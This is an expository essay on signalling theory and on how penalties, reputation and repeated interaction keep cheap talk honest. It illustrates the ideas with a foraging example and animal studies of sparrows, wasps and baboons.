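# Gossip, reputation and social punishment as enforcers of honest speech

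## Why cheap words pose a problem of honesty

Biologists, economists and anthropologists have proposed gossip, reputation and social punishment as some of the mechanisms that explain why people mostly tell the truth, even when they would gain by lying. This needs explaining because a false sentence takes no more physical effort to say than a true one, so nothing in the act of speaking deters a liar. If anything does, it may well be that other people find out about the lie, tell each other, and treat the liar worse.

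Suppose a forager returns to camp from a distant grove of fruit trees. She knows whether the trees are in fruit, but a campmate deciding whether to walk there does not. She is the sender, he is the receiver, and what she tells him is the signal. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, define a signal as a behaviour or bodily trait that one individual uses to influence another by transmitting information. Juice stains on her hands would also inform him, but biologists call such a trace a cue because it did not evolve to inform anyone. In *Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) gives the example of the carbon dioxide that mosquitoes follow to a mammal.

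Her report is cheap talk, meaning a message that does not itself lower the sender's payoff, or lowers it equally whether the message is true or false. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined it more narrowly as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Penalties can work only if "nonverifiable" is dropped from that definition, since nobody can penalise a lie that nobody can ever check. Cheap talk can still have large consequences because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, people act on the words, and those actions change payoffs even though the words themselves do not.

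### What happens when lies pay

Suppose the walk takes the listener 1 unit of effort, a grove in fruit is worth 4 units to him, and the trees are in fruit one day in five. Without news, walking would bring him 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2 on average, so he stays at home. If a truthful forager tells him when the trees are in fruit, he walks only on those days and gains 3 each time.

Whether she tells the truth depends on what she wants him to do. If she needs help carrying the fruit and they split it, she wants him to walk on exactly the days when he would want to, so she has no reason to lie. Now suppose there is a small patch of berries beside the camp, and she gains 2 whenever he is away and she has it to herself. She then wants him gone whatever the state of the grove. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that the sender gains if the receiver believes something false. Farrell and Rabin make the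 same contrast with a job applicant called Sally. When Sally would hate a job that is too hard for her, she can tell the employer how able she is and be believed. When she wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability, the employer has no reason to believe her claim to high ability.

The announcement becomes worthless when too many foragers lie. Suppose a share x of foragers announce "the trees are full" every day, while the rest say so only when it is true. A listener who hears the announcement then finds a full grove with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x). The walk is worthwhile only while that probability stays above one quarter, which means while x is below 0.75. Until then, liars benefit from the trust that honest foragers create. Because liars do better than honest foragers throughout, x keeps rising, and once it passes 0.75 the listener should stay at home whatever he hears. The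 announcement then no longer benefits the foragers either, so they should stop making it if it takes any effort.

The example also shows how lenient the usual standard of honesty is. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) call a signal honest on average if receivers do better by attending to it than by ignoring it. The announcement meets this standard even though half the foragers lie. Searcy and Nowicki also distinguish deceit from error, counting a false signal as deceit only if the sender benefits from the response.

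Their book traces the same problem through the history of the field. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked the older view of animal signals as a cooperative exchange of information, and argued that senders signal in order to manipulate. Searcy and Nowicki think this argument refuted the older view but left receivers with no reason to respond. Receivers who get nothing useful from a signal should evolve to ignore it, and signalling should then disappear. Animals still signal, so the explanation is incomplete.

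Game theorists call the end state a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the listener ignores the forager, she may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, he is right to ignore her. Wolitzky (2024), in his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, observes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even a game between partners with identical interests. It is the only kind of equilibrium when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, or when the listener has two possible actions and the sender always wants the same one, as with the berry patch.

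Biologists ask in addition whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, that is, whether it resists displacement by rare alternatives once it is common. Truthful announcing fails this test in the berry-patch camp, since the first liar to turn up outdoes everyone else. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, studied a milder problem, in which the finder of food would rather keep quiet than lie. A signal costs the sender C_S, a response costs the receiver C_R, and a response when there really is food brings them P_S and P_R. The interests conflict when one of those last two numbers is positive and the other negative. *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a longer treatment of the same game, derives the condition under which calling only for real food, and responding only to calls, is evolutionarily stable:

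P_S > C_S > 0 and P_R > C_R > 0.

Both sides have to benefit overall. A simulation with populations of 100, run for 500 generations at each of 121 combinations of payoffs, gave results compatible with the algebra.

Most conflicts of interest are partial, and some informative talk can survive them. Suppose the listener is going to the grove anyway and has to decide how large a load to prepare for. The amount of fruit lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely, and he wants to match it. The forager eats a share and carries nothing, so she would like him to prepare for 0.1 more than there is. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the load he prepares for and the load they would prefer. Exact reports cannot last, because she would add 0.1, he would subtract it, and she would add more. But she can honestly use two vague words, "a little" for anything below 0.3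 and "a lot" for anything above. He responds by preparing for the midpoint of the range she names, either 0.15 or 0.65. A forager who saw exactly 0.3 would like him to prepare for 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she does not care which word she uses. Anyone who saw less prefers "a little" and anyone who saw more prefers "a lot", so nobody lies.

This is a small case of a model that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The formula in Wolitzky's notes implies that a third word is usable only when her bias is below one twelfth, and that no word means anything when her bias is one quarter or more.

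Sharp conflicts of interest seem to normally make communication collapse, but not always. Godfrey-Smith sums up the intuitive view of opposed interests as "At equilibrium, silence should reign", and then qualifies it. He and Manolo Martínez searched a large sample of simple games and found that the degree of common interest strongly predicted how much information got through. Yet in a few games, some information got through even though sender and receiver ranked the possible actions in exactly opposite orders.

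### Three ways out

A speaker can be honest when her interests don't conflict with the listener's. The forager who needs a carrier is honest because she would lose out if the listener made a mistake. Kinship can also remove the conflict. Noble cites field work on Belding's ground squirrels in which the females who lived among relatives gave most of the alarm calls. A long exchange of favours between two animals that remember each other can have the same effect.

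A signal can also be kept honest if it is hard to produce, and harder still for those who would be lying. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed this in 1975 for displays such as the peacock's tail. *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs*, an essay on a web forum, illustrates it with a gazelle and a cheetah. Any gazelle would like to tell the cheetah that it is too fast to catch, so the cheetah should ignore the claim. But the cheetah has reason to believe a stiff-legged leap higher than a weak gazelle could manage. Speech has no equivalent of the leap, because calling a grove "full" is as easy when it is empty as when it is laden.

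That leaves penalties, the subject of the following sections. With a penalty, the cost of a lie comes from how others respond to it. Searcy and Nowicki separate costs that depend on the receiver, such as retaliation, from the costs of growing or performing a signal. Penalties have a large advantage because, as Lachmann and colleagues proved formally, they need to fall only on liars, so honest signals can be free. Noble remarks that kinship and reciprocity only shift the payoffs until communication benefits both sides, and a penalty shifts them too. If the false announcement carries a loss greater than 2, the forager who wants the berries does better by telling the truth, which is also what the listener wants.

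### When a penalty deters a lie

Lachmann and colleagues state the idea in words: people should resort to costly signals when the expected gains from deception exceed the expected costs of sanction. (A sanction is any cost that others impose on a wrongdoer, from disbelief and shunning to a fine or an attack.) In symbols, let g be what the liar gains over telling the truth, d the chance of detection, and L the loss that follows detection. Losses that come later usually weigh less, so let δ be the discount factor, the present worth of one unit due a period from now, and t the number of periods before the loss arrives. The threat deters the lie when

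d × L × δ^t > g.

The forager gains g = 2 from picking the berries undisturbed for a day. Suppose the camp punishes a detected lie by withholding meat worth L = 10. If the loss is immediate, the chance of detection must exceed 2/10, or 0.2, to deter her. If the loss comes six periods later and δ is 0.9, she values the 10 units at only 5.31 when she decides, and the required chance rises to about 0.38.

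| Periods before the loss | Present weight of a loss of 10 | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 2.82 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.85 | no chance is high enough |

The last row shows that when the loss is delayed too long, even certain detection won't keep a speaker honest unless the loss is heavier.

Mistaken punishment makes lying harder to deter, too. If the camp also punishes honest foragers with probability f, for example because birds stripped the trees overnight, lying adds only (d − f) × L × δ^t to a forager's expected loss. With f = 0.1 and an immediate loss, d has to exceed 0.3.

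Nobody needs to do this arithmetic for it to have an effect. Godfrey-Smith notes that natural selection, trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful individuals can shape how creatures signal, as can deliberate choice. The condition assumes that speakers lie whenever it benefits them, which is too harsh on many people. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

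The inequality is easy to write down. The harder matter is where its numbers come from, and that breaks up into separate questions.

- Who detects the lie? The man who walked to the grove knows that it was empty. He may not know whether it was empty yesterday.
- Who imposes the loss? Shunning a good forager costs the people who shun her. Lachmann and colleagues say openly that a full account would have to explain why such enforcement is itself evolutionarily stable, and they leave that work to others.
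- How does the news travel? If only the victim knows, she loses one man's goodwill. For the whole camp to withhold meat she needs a reputation, meaning beliefs about her past conduct that others use in deciding how to treat her.
- Why is the report true? Much of a reputation spreads by gossip, talk that evaluates someone who is absent. Gossip is cheap talk as well, and a rival could invent the empty grove.
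- Does the loss fall on whoever chose the words? It does in the forager's case. It may not where the speaker is a messenger, a company spokesman or an AI model whose good name belongs to its developer.

### The first speakers

Courts, contracts and written records now raise d and L without much effort from the person deceived. The first speakers had none of these, yet the problem must have had a solution for them if language was to get started. Lachmann and colleagues doubt that language evolved "in an Eden of coincident interests", so shared interests alone were probably not the solution.

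The anthropologist Chris Knight, who has pressed this difficulty hardest, imagines in *Ritual/Speech Coevolution* (1998) that unusually clever wild chimpanzees develop a set of calls with conventional meanings. The calls take almost no effort, so even small gains make deception worthwhile, and soon no animal listens. He adds that each additional trusting listener makes lying more rewarding, while nobody has a reason to speak, truthfully or otherwise, to a population of sceptics. An honest strategy therefore has to be common before it is safe, and it is hard to see how it became common. Farrell and Rabin can dismiss the babbling equilibrium as absurd among people who share a language, because such people start from what the words usually mean, but this answer does not apply to people whose words did not yet have a usual meaning.

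Knight compares a world without enforcement to a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Drivers get nowhere by indicating and have to push through with the whole vehicle. In *Language Co-evolved with the Rule of Law*, Knight concludes that speech presupposes something like law, meaning agreements that a community enforces. Two people who meet every day can punish each other's lies by ceasing to listen, so this conclusion may be too strong. But Knight considered that remedy and found it too local. In a large and open population, a liar can exploit one gullible victim after another, each in a different place. She gets away with it as long as she travels faster than the news about her, which is one reason some theorists have looked for the origin of language in gossip.

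## How penalties for lying can make honest signals free

The camp can punish a liar once news of her lie spreads. For a quarter of a century, many biologists believed that honest signallers had to bear heavy burdens too. If they were right, human speech would be a puzzle, because most true sentences place almost no burden on their speakers. Lachmann and colleagues argued in their 2001 paper that only those who exaggerate need to face the threat of a heavy penalty.

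### Zahavi's handicap principle

Amotz Zahavi proposed that waste itself makes a signal such as the peacock's tail believable, much as burning money would prove that someone has money to burn. He called this the handicap principle and extended it to all communication. Critics at first found it odd that natural selection should favour waste, as Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) recount in *A general signalling theory*. Opinion changed in 1990, when the biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to prove Zahavi right. In the model, a male's display depends on his condition, and the same display reduces the chance of survival more for a male in poor condition. Grafen concluded that any signal of quality must be a handicap, and this became the usual textbook explanation.

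A small example shows why that conclusion goes too far. Suppose a long tail brings any male extra matings worth 3 units, but the burden of the tail takes away 2 units from a healthy male and 4 from a sickly one. Healthy males gain 1 unit overall by growing a long tail and sickly males would lose 1, so a long tail is an honest sign of health. The 4-unit loss deters sickly males from copying healthy ones, and it would still do so if healthy males could grow long tails without any loss. If a long tail took 2 units from every male, they would all grow one, and females would learn nothing about their health despite the loss to every male.

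### The price of exaggerating

Lachmann and colleagues put this point in general form. A sender has some quality q, such as strength, hunger or skill, which she knows and the receiver does not. She sends a signal s, and the receiver responds with an action r. Her payoff is

H(q, r) − D(q, s),

where H is what the response is worth to her and D is what it costs a sender of her quality to send that signal. She does better when the receiver overrates her, and the receiver does better by judging her correctly, so their interests conflict.

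The question is whether such a game can have a separating equilibrium, in which senders of different quality always send different signals, so that the receiver can work out each sender's exact quality. This asks for more than the words "a little" and "a lot" could deliver in the fruit-load example. Theorists already knew that vague signals of that sort could be almost free, but they thought that full honesty was expensive. Lachmann and colleagues answer with a toy cost function:

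D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and D(q, s) = ∞ if s > q.

Suppose a sender can claim any quality up to her true one without penalty, but dies if she claims more. Every sender then claims exactly her true quality, because a lower claim would earn her a worse response, and no one is penalized.

A penalty can deter lying without being fatal. Suppose each forager announces how many baskets of fruit she can pick in a day, and the camp gives her one unit of meat for each basket she claims. It later fines her k units for each basket she falls short. A forager who can pick four baskets but claims six gains 2 extra units and is fined 2k, so exaggerating leaves her worse off whenever k is greater than 1. With k = 1.5, she ends up 1 unit worse off than if she had claimed four. An honest forager is never fined, however large k is.

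Real costs may not jump so abruptly, so Lachmann and colleagues also proved the result for smooth cost functions. Let q′ be the quality that a sender claims, and r̂(q′) the receiver's best response to a sender who really has that quality. For the truth to be the sender's best choice, a slightly higher claim must add exactly as much cost as benefit at the point where q′ equals q:

∂D(q, q′)/∂q′ = ∂H(q, r̂(q′))/∂q′.

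The equation fixes how steeply the cost must be rising at the truth, but not how high it has already risen by then. An honest sender's total cost is the area under the slope between the claim that amounts to silence and the truth, which can be tiny. In the basket example, the slope must reach 1 at the truth. If the slope stays at zero until 0.02 of a basket below the truth, then climbs evenly to 1 and keeps climbing, the honest forager loses ½ × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01 units of meat. If the slope climbs ten times as sharply, she loses 0.001.

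They then applied the method to two models that had done much to persuade biologists that honesty requires a large sacrifice. With a suitable cost function, honest males in Grafen's courtship model lose less than 0.01 in the model's units. In biologist Charles Godfray's model of nestlings begging for food, honest chicks lose less than 0.001.

A suitable cost function must also exist in nature. A begging chick's calls may attract predators, and the danger is the same whether the chick is starving or full. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging should be costly in that case. Honest signals can be free only if the costs of signalling depend closely on whether the signal is true.

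### Peacocks, sparrows and verification

Other individuals can penalize lying because they can find out whether a claim was true before they respond to it. The standard example is the black bib on the throat of a male house sparrow. Growing a slightly larger bib takes hardly any effort, yet biologists have long thought that bib size advertises fighting ability. They call the bib a badge of status, a type of conventional signal, which means its honesty depends on how receivers respond rather than on how hard it is to produce. If a weak male grew a large bib, his rivals would attack him and expose the bluff.

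Lachmann and colleagues explain the difference between the peacock and the sparrow by how easily the receiver can check the claim. A sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can move closer or, at worst, start a fight. A peahen wants to know about a male's genetic quality, which shows only in the survival and fertility of her offspring, long after she has chosen. She can't test the claim in time or punish the male if it turns out to be false. Since a bluffing male has little chance of being caught, and only after a long delay, no later penalty could deter him, so the deterrent has to be the burden of growing the tail.

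Cheap conventional signals should therefore occur when the parties share an interest, or when their interests conflict over something the receiver can verify. Costly signals should occur in other cases. Lachmann and colleagues expect the same of people, who mostly talk to others they will meet again, about things the listener will eventually find out. People should use expensive displays with strangers they will meet only once, or to signal qualities that nobody can check. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of conspicuous consumption, the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for spending meant to show off wealth.

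Penalties imposed by receivers may also last longer over evolutionary time. When honesty depends on the effort of growing a tail, any male who can grow one with less effort has an advantage, and a series of such changes could make the signal unreliable. A sparrow cannot reduce the penalty for bluffing, because his rivals impose it. The rivals could reduce it by attacking less. Lachmann and colleagues think they have little reason to, but that depends on how much an attack harms the attacker.

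### Do animals really punish false badges?

Lachmann and colleagues offered both birds as idealised cases, and neither has held up well. The first experiments on false badges used a different species, Harris's sparrow. In the 1970s the ornithologist Sievert Rohwer dyed low-ranking sparrows to give them the dark plumage of dominant birds. Other birds attacked them, and they did not rise in rank. Birds given testosterone as well as dye did rise, presumably because they now behaved like dominant birds. The attacks therefore seem to have been a response to the mismatch between plumage and behaviour.

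Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported similar punishment in paper wasps in 2004. The females have black facial markings that, in their sample, correlated with body size and dominance. Tibbetts and Dale altered some of the faces and staged contests between pairs of wasps that had never met. Subordinate wasps with altered faces received considerably more aggression from their dominant opponents than did controls with unaltered patterns. This tests the theory more directly than any correlation between badges and rank, because the experimenters created the false signals themselves and observed how opponents responded.

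The house sparrow's bib is a more disputed signal of status. In *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether males with larger bibs rank higher. They combined 13 published studies with six unpublished datasets, including their own. For seven of the published studies, they obtained the original records and reanalysed them using a common method. They compared each male's bib size with his rank, which they worked out from contests over food, water, sand baths and roosts.

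| Quantity | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average link between bib size and rank, all studies | 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.45 |
| Average link in the unpublished data | −0.09 | −0.37 to 0.18 |
| Amount by which published estimates exceeded unpublished ones | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 |

On the scale they used, 0.10 is a small effect and 0.31 a medium one. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine studies had found a medium-to-large effect. The gap between published and unpublished results suggests that mostly favourable results had reached the journals, and the published effects also shrank towards zero over the years. Few people would now choose the bib as their best example of an honest signal, but the evidence does not rule out a modest link. The groups were small, with a median of six birds, so a typical published test had only an 8.5% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20.

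These results matter to the argument about punishment because, if a bib reveals little about its owner's rank, other males' attacks have little honesty to protect. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues found only two studies that had tested the idea experimentally in house sparrows, and both were inconclusive. Rohwer's results stand because Harris's sparrows are a different species, but later studies have repeatedly challenged the wasps' badge.

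The evidence is more favourable in a related bird, the tree sparrow. *Morphological characteristics convey social status signals in captive tree sparrows (Passer montanus)* reports that badge size predicted success in threats, while bill length predicted success in attacks. That would make sense if badges settle disputes before the birds fight. The study also notes that badges may matter less between birds that know each other.

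The peacock's train is a doubtful example of a signal kept honest by its cost. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) cite studies finding that the train did not hinder males' movement and that males with longer trains took off faster. These findings count against the view that the train is a burden, though a male strong enough to grow a long train may also be strong enough to take off quickly with it.

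The mathematics still holds, because it describes what would happen if receivers reliably punished false claims. But the evidence from birds gives only limited support to the claim that punishment keeps speech honest.

### Which falsehoods people punish

Lachmann and colleagues give the human example of a dealer selling a used car that does 20 miles to the gallon. If he says it does 30, the buyer will be angry when he finds out, and may sue him, hit him or damage his reputation. If he says it does 10, he is wrong by the same amount, but the buyer has a better car than expected and no reason to retaliate.

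The penalty therefore rises steeply on one side of the truth and stays flat on the other, much like the toy cost function. Nobody has to design it that way, because people mostly punish falsehoods that harm them. Which side is punished depends on who stands to gain. If the dealer were buying the car from someone who did not know its mileage, he would cheat the owner by understating it, and the understatement would anger the owner.

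Penalties of this kind therefore protect listeners from harm, but they don't make speech accurate in general. False modesty goes unpunished, and so does a boast that nobody acts on.

The example also helps with a feature of language that had led some theorists to dismiss handicap arguments. A word's sound has nothing to do with its meaning, and a boast takes no more breath than a modest claim. In the older models, a signal's meaning had to depend on how burdensome it was to produce. When the burden comes from listeners' punishment instead, a word can have any sound they understand. The buyer punishes the dealer's claim of 30 miles whatever the word for "thirty" sounds like.

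### Why penalties must attach to whole sentences

Human language builds sentences out of reusable words, which makes it very hard to keep speakers honest through the cost of the words themselves. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a fairly sympathetic kinsman for food in a language of six words. He says "goat", "rabbit" or "apple", then "one", "two" or "three", so he can make nine different requests.

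Suppose he needs one goat, but a second would still be worth 10 units to him. To stop him from saying "goat, two", he must lose over 10 units more by saying "two" than by saying "one". Now suppose another man needs two apples, and the second apple is worth 1 unit to him. He would lose more than 10 units by saying "two" and gain only 1, so he doesn't ask for the second apple. Making the loss small enough for him to ask would also make it too small to stop the lie about goats. No set of fixed losses for the separate words allows all nine requests and keeps them all honest. Negation and conjunctions add to the problem, because a single "not" can turn a greedy request into a modest one.

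A kinsman who checks on the family's needs avoids this difficulty because he responds to the claim made by the whole sentence. He can punish a false "goat, two" by withholding 12 units of help, and a false "apple, two" by withholding 2. The family loses nothing by making a truthful request. Lachmann and colleagues conclude that signals had to change from the peacock's type to the sparrow's before sentences made of words could evolve.

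That conclusion seems right where interests conflict, but it is too broad as a claim about all language. Two relatives who want exactly the same thing could combine words without any penalties, since neither would gain by lying. Some whole utterances could also in principle be physically harder to produce than others, but it is hard to see how the effort could vary with the meaning of every new sentence.

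### When listeners mishear

Listeners can punish only what they think they heard, so they may punish an honest speaker by mistake. If a sparrow misreads a rival's honest bib as too large, for example, the two may fight. Lachmann and colleagues show that such errors round off the sharp corner in the cost function, so that honest signallers incur costs too. In their model, signallers tell the truth at no cost when there are no errors. When they add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, honest signallers start to incur penalties.

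In the basket example, suppose the camp hears the forager's number correctly half the time, one basket too high a quarter of the time, and one too low a quarter of the time. It pays her for the number it hears and fines her k for each basket by which that number exceeds what she can pick. If she is honest, the errors in her pay cancel out on average, but she still pays an average fine of k/4 because she gets no refund when the camp hears too low a number.

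If she adds one basket to her claim, she gains 1 unit of meat but her expected fine rises from k/4 to k, so she loses overall only if k is above 4/3. Without errors, k only had to be above 1. If she claims one basket too few, she loses 1 unit of meat but avoids the expected fine of k/4, so she gains overall if k is above 4.

| Fine per basket (k) | Forager's best claim | Average fine she pays |
|---|---|---|
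| 1 | more than she can pick | 1.00 or more |
| 2 | the truth | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | the truth | 0.88 |
| 6 | one basket too few | 0 |

A harsher penalty isn't always better when listeners make mistakes, because it harms truthful people more and eventually leads them to understate what they know. Listeners could learn to correct for this by adding a basket to every claim, but only if they realised that people were understating.

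Lachmann and colleagues argue that when misunderstandings are penalised, natural selection should favour signals that are precise and hard to misread, including signals that repeat the same information. A forager who says "four" and holds up four fingers lowers her risk of an undeserved fine. But when the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, using fewer, broader signals can reduce signalling costs enough to leave both better off, even though the listener learns less.

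### Trade-offs instead of costs

Szabolcs Számadó, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, has since joined Zachar, Penn and others in arguing that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They want to explain honesty by trade-offs, in which a signaller can gain more of one thing only by giving up some of another. A male's display, for instance, may gain him mates but reduce his chance of survival.

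In their 2023 paper, Számadó and colleagues work backwards from honesty to the costs that would produce it. A signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, which brings a benefit B(z). The receiver is willing to give a signaller of that quality the amount ẑ. They look for a function T which, when added to B, makes it best for the signaller to ask for exactly ẑ. Leaving out higher-order terms, which can take any value, they find

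T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)²,

where ε is any positive number. The term with B′ cancels the temptation to ask for a little more, and the last term makes the signaller worse off for straying in either direction. D(q) is what an honest signaller gains or loses by signalling, apart from the receiver's response.

For a forager who gets one unit of meat for each basket she claims, B(z) is simply z. Adding the two functions then gives a total payoff of

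ẑ + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)².

This is highest at z = ẑ whatever the value of D(q). The camp could take 1 unit from every forager who speaks, take nothing or give her 1 unit, and an honest claim would still be her best one. So an honest signal can itself be costly, free or even profitable. Similar results hold when survival and mating success are multiplied rather than added, although the terms are then no longer independent.

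Számadó and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people played a signalling game. Participants were honest in every version in which the trade-off depended on their condition, whether honest signals were costly, free or rewarding. This supports the mathematics, but the experimenter set the payoffs, so the result is little evidence about the penalties people impose on each other outside the laboratory.

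For speech, this changes the explanation less than the papers' titles suggest. The 2001 paper already attributed honesty to the cost of deviating from the truth. The 2025 synthesis by Számadó and colleagues treats punishment by others as one of several sources of trade-offs, and adds the requirement that different signallers face different trade-offs. If harmless butterflies can grow a warning pattern with the same trade-offs as poisonous ones, they will grow it too. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, Zachar suggests asking what it would cost a particular person to fake a signal, including what that person could have done instead.

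The forager's case shows why verification matters. Lying takes no extra effort, so the only difference between a lying forager's position and an honest one's is that the camp is more likely to punish the liar. If nobody can tell a lie from bad luck, that difference disappears. A heavier penalty would then frighten honest foragers into silence without giving anyone a reason to prefer the truth.

The trade-off view also helps predict who will lie. Some animals close to death put more effort into sexual display, perhaps because they have little future left to protect. A forager about to leave the camp for good is in a similar position, since most of the penalty for lying would come after she had gone.

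Researchers also disagree about how much honesty to expect. Searcy and Nowicki held that signals must be honest on average for receivers to keep attending to them. Penn and Számadó (2021), in a commentary on *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, deny that theory requires even this, and note that some models contain a great deal of deception. They think language can work even if it isn't completely reliable and the interests of speakers and listeners differ. If so, penalties for lying can be useful even if they are imperfect.

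### What the 2001 argument leaves open

Lachmann and colleagues call their account of language a sketch and name two things it lacks. One is a formal model in which words acquire arbitrary meanings and social enforcement keeps those meanings stable. Earlier models had shown how arbitrary meanings can arise, but they typically assumed that speakers and listeners want the same thing. But a listener can punish someone for misusing a word only if the word already has an accepted use. The buyer can complain about "thirty" because everyone agrees on what it means. The first speakers might have found it hard to tell a liar from someone who used the sound differently.

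The proof that honest signals can be free doesn't solve Knight's problem of how honest speech first became common, because it starts from a population in which receivers already understand and respond to the signals. As Számadó and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper, models of an honest equilibrium cannot show that a population will ever reach it. The population might settle into a partly dishonest arrangement instead.

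The model also leaves out why anyone enforces honesty. The cost function D specifies the penalty for a false claim, but somebody has to impose it by fighting the bluffing sparrow, suing the dealer or refusing the forager her meat. If punishing takes time or risks injury, each member of the camp would do better to leave it to the others. If they all did so, D would be zero for every claim, true or false, and the forager could falsely say that the trees were full without being punished.

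## Who punishes liars, and what it costs them

The man who walked to an empty grove has more reason to respond than anyone else in the camp. He wasted the walk, he knows the forager's announcement was false, and she may tell him something else tomorrow. At a minimum, he can stop believing her. That takes no strength or allies, and it hurts her if she would have gained from his trust later.

### When the deceived stop listening

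Disbelief can't deter anyone if people forget who lied to them. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) simulated 500 players who met at random and kept no record of each other. In each encounter, a sender saw the roll of a die and told a number to a receiver, who then guessed the roll. Players tended to copy strategies that earned more. When a successful lie helped the sender and harmed the receiver, most senders ended up lying and most receivers disbelieving them, in proportions that varied with the payoffs. In the game's only equilibrium, senders lie five times in six. A number picked at random would be wrong just as often, so receivers learn nothing about the roll from the messages.

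The outcome can be different when the same two individuals keep meeting. In 2000, the anthropologist Joan Silk and two colleagues published a model in which signals that take little effort to send stay honest despite a conflict of interest, if the interactions are repeated. A liar gains once but then loses the benefit of being believed at later meetings.

The simplest version of the condition uses the symbols from the deterrence inequality. Let g be the gain from one lie and v the average gain, per later meeting, from being believed. Let δ now allow for the chance that there is no next meeting, as well as for delay. If the receiver always detects a lie and never believes the liar again, honesty pays when

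v × δ / (1 − δ) > g.

In the berry-patch camp, the forager gains 2 whenever the man leaves. If she is honest, he leaves only when the trees are in fruit, one day in five, so his trust is worth 0.4 a day to her on average. A lie on an empty day gains her 2 at once but loses her 0.4 on every later day. She does better by telling the truth if δ is above 5/6, which means she expects more than five further days with him. A bigger berry patch would not change this threshold, because it would raise the gain from lying and the value of his trust by the same proportion.

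If δ is 0.95, he needs to ignore her for at least six days to make the lie unprofitable. A limited penalty is useful when he can make mistakes, because permanent disbelief would end a valuable relationship the first time birds stripped the trees overnight.

Over time, repeated meetings can satisfy Noble's condition that both sides benefit, even though a particular lie would pay on the day.

Cheap talk can also stay informative in the laboratory. In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) let participants announce their intended moves in a repeated game where random errors sometimes changed their actions. Most participants announced their intentions honestly. The experiment did not isolate fear of being disbelieved as the reason, and some participants may simply have disliked lying.

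### Monkeys that announce peaceful intentions

Silk and her colleagues illustrated their model with female rhesus macaques, which use calls that take little effort to ease interactions with females whose interests conflict with their own. A later, much larger study examined similar calls in baboons. A baboon mother who sees another female approaching has to decide whether to stay or move away, because the other female may want to groom her, handle her infant or attack her. A soft grunt takes almost no effort, so a female who meant to attack could easily grunt first.

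Silk, Seyfarth and Cheney (2016), in *Strategic Use of Affiliative Vocalizations by Wild Female Baboons*, analysed 12,263 approaches among 64 adult females in Botswana. The approaching female grunted in 28% of them. The odds that she would behave aggressively were about eight times as high when she stayed silent as when she grunted. The odds of friendly contact, such as grooming, were four times as high when she grunted. Both comparisons accounted for kinship and rank.

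Females grunted most when approaching animals that had reason to be unsure of them. The odds of grunting were half as high when a female approached her mother or daughter as when she approached a non-relative. Mothers and daughters rarely fight, and a grunt made no difference to whether they had friendly contact. Sisters are less predictable. They grunted to each other about as often as non-relatives did, and sisters who fought more also grunted more.

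Silk and colleagues found that females grunted more when approaching lower-ranking animals, which had more to fear from them, than when approaching higher-ranking ones. This counts against the explanation that the grunts merely expressed anxiety, because anxious females should have grunted more to higher-ranking animals, which are more dangerous.

The baboons show that signals that take little effort can be reliable among animals that meet repeatedly and sometimes compete, but not that disbelief is what keeps them reliable. To test that, a researcher would have to make a female's grunts misleading, as experimenters did with the sparrows' plumage and the wasps' faces, and see whether her companions later ignored them. Females may also grunt honestly because attacking a low-ranking companion usually gains them too little to make deception worthwhile.

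### Building trust for one large lie

A speaker's good record can also make her more dangerous. In 1985 the economist Joel Sobel published a theory of credibility in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who shares his interests, or an enemy, who wants him to make mistakes. An enemy who always lied would soon reveal herself, so she may do better to tell the truth until the receiver trusts her, and then deceive him when more is at stake.

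The forager can do this without any unusual skill. With δ at 0.9, the man's future trust is worth 3.6 units to her, so she won't give it up for an ordinary day's berries worth 2. Then one day she finds a bees' nest near the camp, with honey worth 20 to her if he is away. She tells him that the empty grove is full, and although this loses her his trust, she gains far more than she loses.

He benefited from her earlier honesty, but he was wrong to treat it as evidence about a day when she had far more to gain by lying. Suppose he first thinks she is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that a friend would never lie while an enemy would lie at 40% of opportunities. After one true report, the probability that she is a friend rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. After five, it is 93%. But if an enemy would lie only about something as valuable as honey, he learns nothing about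 which she is from true reports on ordinary days, because friends and enemies would both make them.

Sobel's theory also explains how honesty can survive in a relationship with a known last day. An enemy has nothing to lose by lying on that day, so a listener who knew she was an enemy would ignore her. She would then have no reason to protect her credibility the day before, so she would lie then too, and so on back to the first day. But if the listener thinks she may be a friend, she has a reason to act like a friend at first.

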